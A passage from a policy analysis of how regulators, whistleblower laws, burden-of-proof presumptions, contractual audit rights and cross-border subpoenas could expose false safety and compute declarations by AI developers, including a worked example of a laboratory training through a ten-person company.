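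| Securities law | Anyone, in connection with buying or selling securities | SEC; prosecutors; investors | 20 years in prison; $25 million for a company | Amounts and performers, if they affect investors |

### Two settled cases

In January 2025 the SEC settled a case against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. The SEC found that Presto had presented the speech technology as its own, although until September 2022 every system in use ran on another company's technology. Presto later claimed that its own version eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

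Both false claims were about who did the work. Another company supplied the technology, and human workers completed most of the orders. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

Delphia, an investment adviser, settled with the SEC in March 2024 and paid $225,000, also without admitting or denying the findings. It had told clients that it used AI to analyse their personal data and choose better investments, but it had never built the system. The SEC found that Delphia admitted this to government examiners in 2021 but kept making similar claims in advertisements. A developer could make a false safety pledge in the same way, by advertising a programme that it had never started.

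These cases are more encouraging about what the law covers than about deterrence. The SEC already regulated the companies, since Presto had listed shares and Delphia was a registered adviser. A private AI developer must not deceive people who buy its shares either, but it does not file the regular public reports that help the SEC notice false claims.

### Protection for employees who report

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who keeps a compute cluster's job logs, or an accountant who pays its rent, would often be a better witness to a false compute declaration but may not qualify. If not, they would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law to a government agency. According to the California State Assembly, legislators removed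 contractors from SB 53's protection.

The employee must report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Outside evaluators are not on this list, although one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 wrote that talking to METR was part of his job. The employee also needs reasonable cause to believe the information shows a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a violation of the Act, and a false headcount of safety staff might show neither.

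SB 53 makes retaliation easier for an employee to prove. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor. The developer then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. The court can order the developer to pay the employee's legal fees and can temporarily block a dismissal. It must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. The Illinois Act protects similar employees but has no equivalent rule on proof.

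The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects more kinds of worker: employees, self-employed people and those who work for contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A data labeller three companies removed from the developer could therefore qualify. Once a worker shows that they made a protected report and then suffered harm, the court presumes that the harm was retaliation. Each member state sets its own penalties. The European Commission has had an anonymous reporting channel for the AI Act since November 2025.

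None of these AI laws pays whistleblowers. Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15–30% of what it recovers. In the example of the junior staff, the informant could receive $450,000–$900,000 of the $3 million. That much money might persuade someone to risk their career, though it may also attract weak claims.

### Making the declarer prove its case

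A regulator without a whistleblower may find it almost impossible to trace work through foreign suppliers. US customs law addresses this by shifting the burden of proof to importers. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, officials presume that goods made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by certain listed organisations, involved forced labour. They bar the goods unless the importer provides clear and convincing evidence to the contrary, follows official guidance and answers all the government's questions. An importer can also show that the presumption does not apply, for example by tracing all of a shirt's cotton to Texas.

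The rule gives importers a reason to collect records before they order the goods, when suppliers are most willing to provide them. A similar rule for AI could create a presumption that whoever received a model's weights commissioned its training, or that unexplained compute at a data centre was used for the largest training run declared there. The developer could rebut the presumption with job logs, payroll records and invoices.

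The EU's AI Act already shifts the burden of proof in a limited way, because the provider of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP must rebut a presumption of systemic risk. But the Commission must first learn that the model exceeded the threshold, so the presumption does not help it detect understated compute.

Shifting the burden of proof can also harm honest developers. A start-up might lose records or depend on a foreign supplier whose government forbids it to answer, and then be unable to rebut the presumption even if its declaration was true. Regulators should therefore use such presumptions to decide who must file a notice or undergo an audit, not to convict anyone of fraud. Prosecutors in a criminal case would still have to prove that the person knew the statement was false.

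### Audit rights in contracts

A company can also obtain records through its contracts, without waiting for a regulator, but a contract normally binds only those who sign it. If a developer's vendor subcontracts the work, the developer cannot demand the subcontractor's payslips unless the vendor has also obtained the right to them.

US government contracts have long used flow-down clauses to solve this. A standard clause gives officials the right to examine a contractor's records and requires the contractor to include the same clause in many of its larger subcontracts. For AI data work, the clause could require every supplier to:

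1. keep work logs, payslips and invoices for five years
2. give an outside auditor access within ten days
3. name every subcontractor before work begins
4. include these four conditions in its own subcontracts

A developer could withhold part of its payment until it received the records. Cloud companies already accept inspections from some customers. EU rules for digital services in finance, for example, require a bank's contract with a provider that supports its critical functions to give the bank and its regulator audit rights.

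If the second supplier leaves the clause out of its contract with the third, the developer can sue the first supplier but still has no right to see the third supplier's payslips. A subcontractor that nobody disclosed will not have signed the clause either, and Caro and colleagues found that 36% of clothing orders involved such subcontractors. If the developer prefers not to know who did the work, a regulator would need the power to make it use its audit rights.

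### Records in other countries

About 75% of data centres lie outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues. To obtain records from their operators, the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging developers to voluntarily request these records from their compute providers as proof of compliance.

The location of the chips matters less if the developer has its own copies of the records. Article 91 applies to a provider that places its model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. Most providers from outside the EU must appoint a representative there. If the provider does not comply, the Commission can fine it and ultimately restrict or withdraw its model. These rules would not force an independent data centre in Texas to show whether the developer's invoices were complete.

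Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American cloud companies must give US authorities data in their possession or control in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store the data abroad. But a foreign law may forbid the disclosure. China's Data Security Law, for example, prohibits organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement without Chinese approval. A developer could use such a law as an excuse to withhold records, but an employee who handed them over might really risk prosecution.

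### Unclear promises and the White House accord

Even complete records cannot show that a developer broke a promise whose meaning is unclear. OpenAI's 20% pledge could mean anything from 0.5% to 20% of its compute in the hypothetical year described earlier, and a regulator alleging deception would have to show how a reasonable reader understood it. Unlike a false report about the past, a promise about the future is deceptive mainly if the speaker did not intend to keep it or had no reasonable basis for expecting to. A court might consider the reported remark by an OpenAI executive that the commitment had never been realistic, but the remark would not settle what the company intended in July 2023.

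The White House accord of September 2026 has a similar problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may conduct them, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. A signatory could hire a firm that had helped to design its safety controls and still claim to have complied. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her description of the gap seems correct. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will forbid auditors to assess their own work, but only in audits the law covers.

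The accord is voluntary, so a company that hired no assessor would face no penalty under it. But if a signatory falsely told customers that an independent assessor had approved its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive. Regulators should therefore ask companies to report each year what they have done, with names and dates, because such a report is easier to prove false than a promise.

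### Applying these laws to the ten-person company

In the earlier example, a laboratory prepays most of the ten-person company's rent, sends the engineers and receives the weights. Suppose the laboratory and the company are both in California, the data centre is in Texas, and the laboratory releases the model in the United States and Europe.

| Legal tool | Record it could reach | Main obstacle |
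|---|---|---|
| EU request under Article 91 | The laboratory's training logs, compute calculations and agreements with the company | The compute provider and banks do not have to answer |
| Subpoena from California's Attorney General | Lease, bank transfers, secondment agreement, messages | Needs a lawful investigation; courts may have to enforce it outside California |
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Safety assessments and who carried them out | The company may be too small to need an audit |
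| Illinois ownership statement, from 2027 | Names of the company's founders | The laboratory owns no shares |
| Report by a seconded engineer | First-hand account of who gave the orders | The engineer may not qualify for protection under SB 53 |
| False Claims Act | Invoices and labour records for government work | Applies only if someone claims federal money |

Even a truthful ownership statement would be of little use. The Illinois Act's definition of a "person" is more helpful, because it includes a "group of persons acting in concert". The Attorney General could argue that the laboratory and the company formed such a group, and so were one developer with the laboratory's revenue. No court has yet interpreted the phrase in this Act. SB 53's definitions include no equivalent, so in California the argument would depend on whether the laboratory "initiated" the training or controlled the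 company.

A subpoena would probably reveal the most. The Attorney General could start with the compute provider's invoices, find the laboratory's name on the payments, and then demand the secondment agreement and the engineers' messages. A seconded engineer could save investigators months by telling them which messages to look for. If the laboratory was the developer, it could owe up to $1 million for failing to publish a transparency report for the model. The ten-person company would owe nothing under SB 53, even for a deliberate lie about catastrophic risk, unless it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million.
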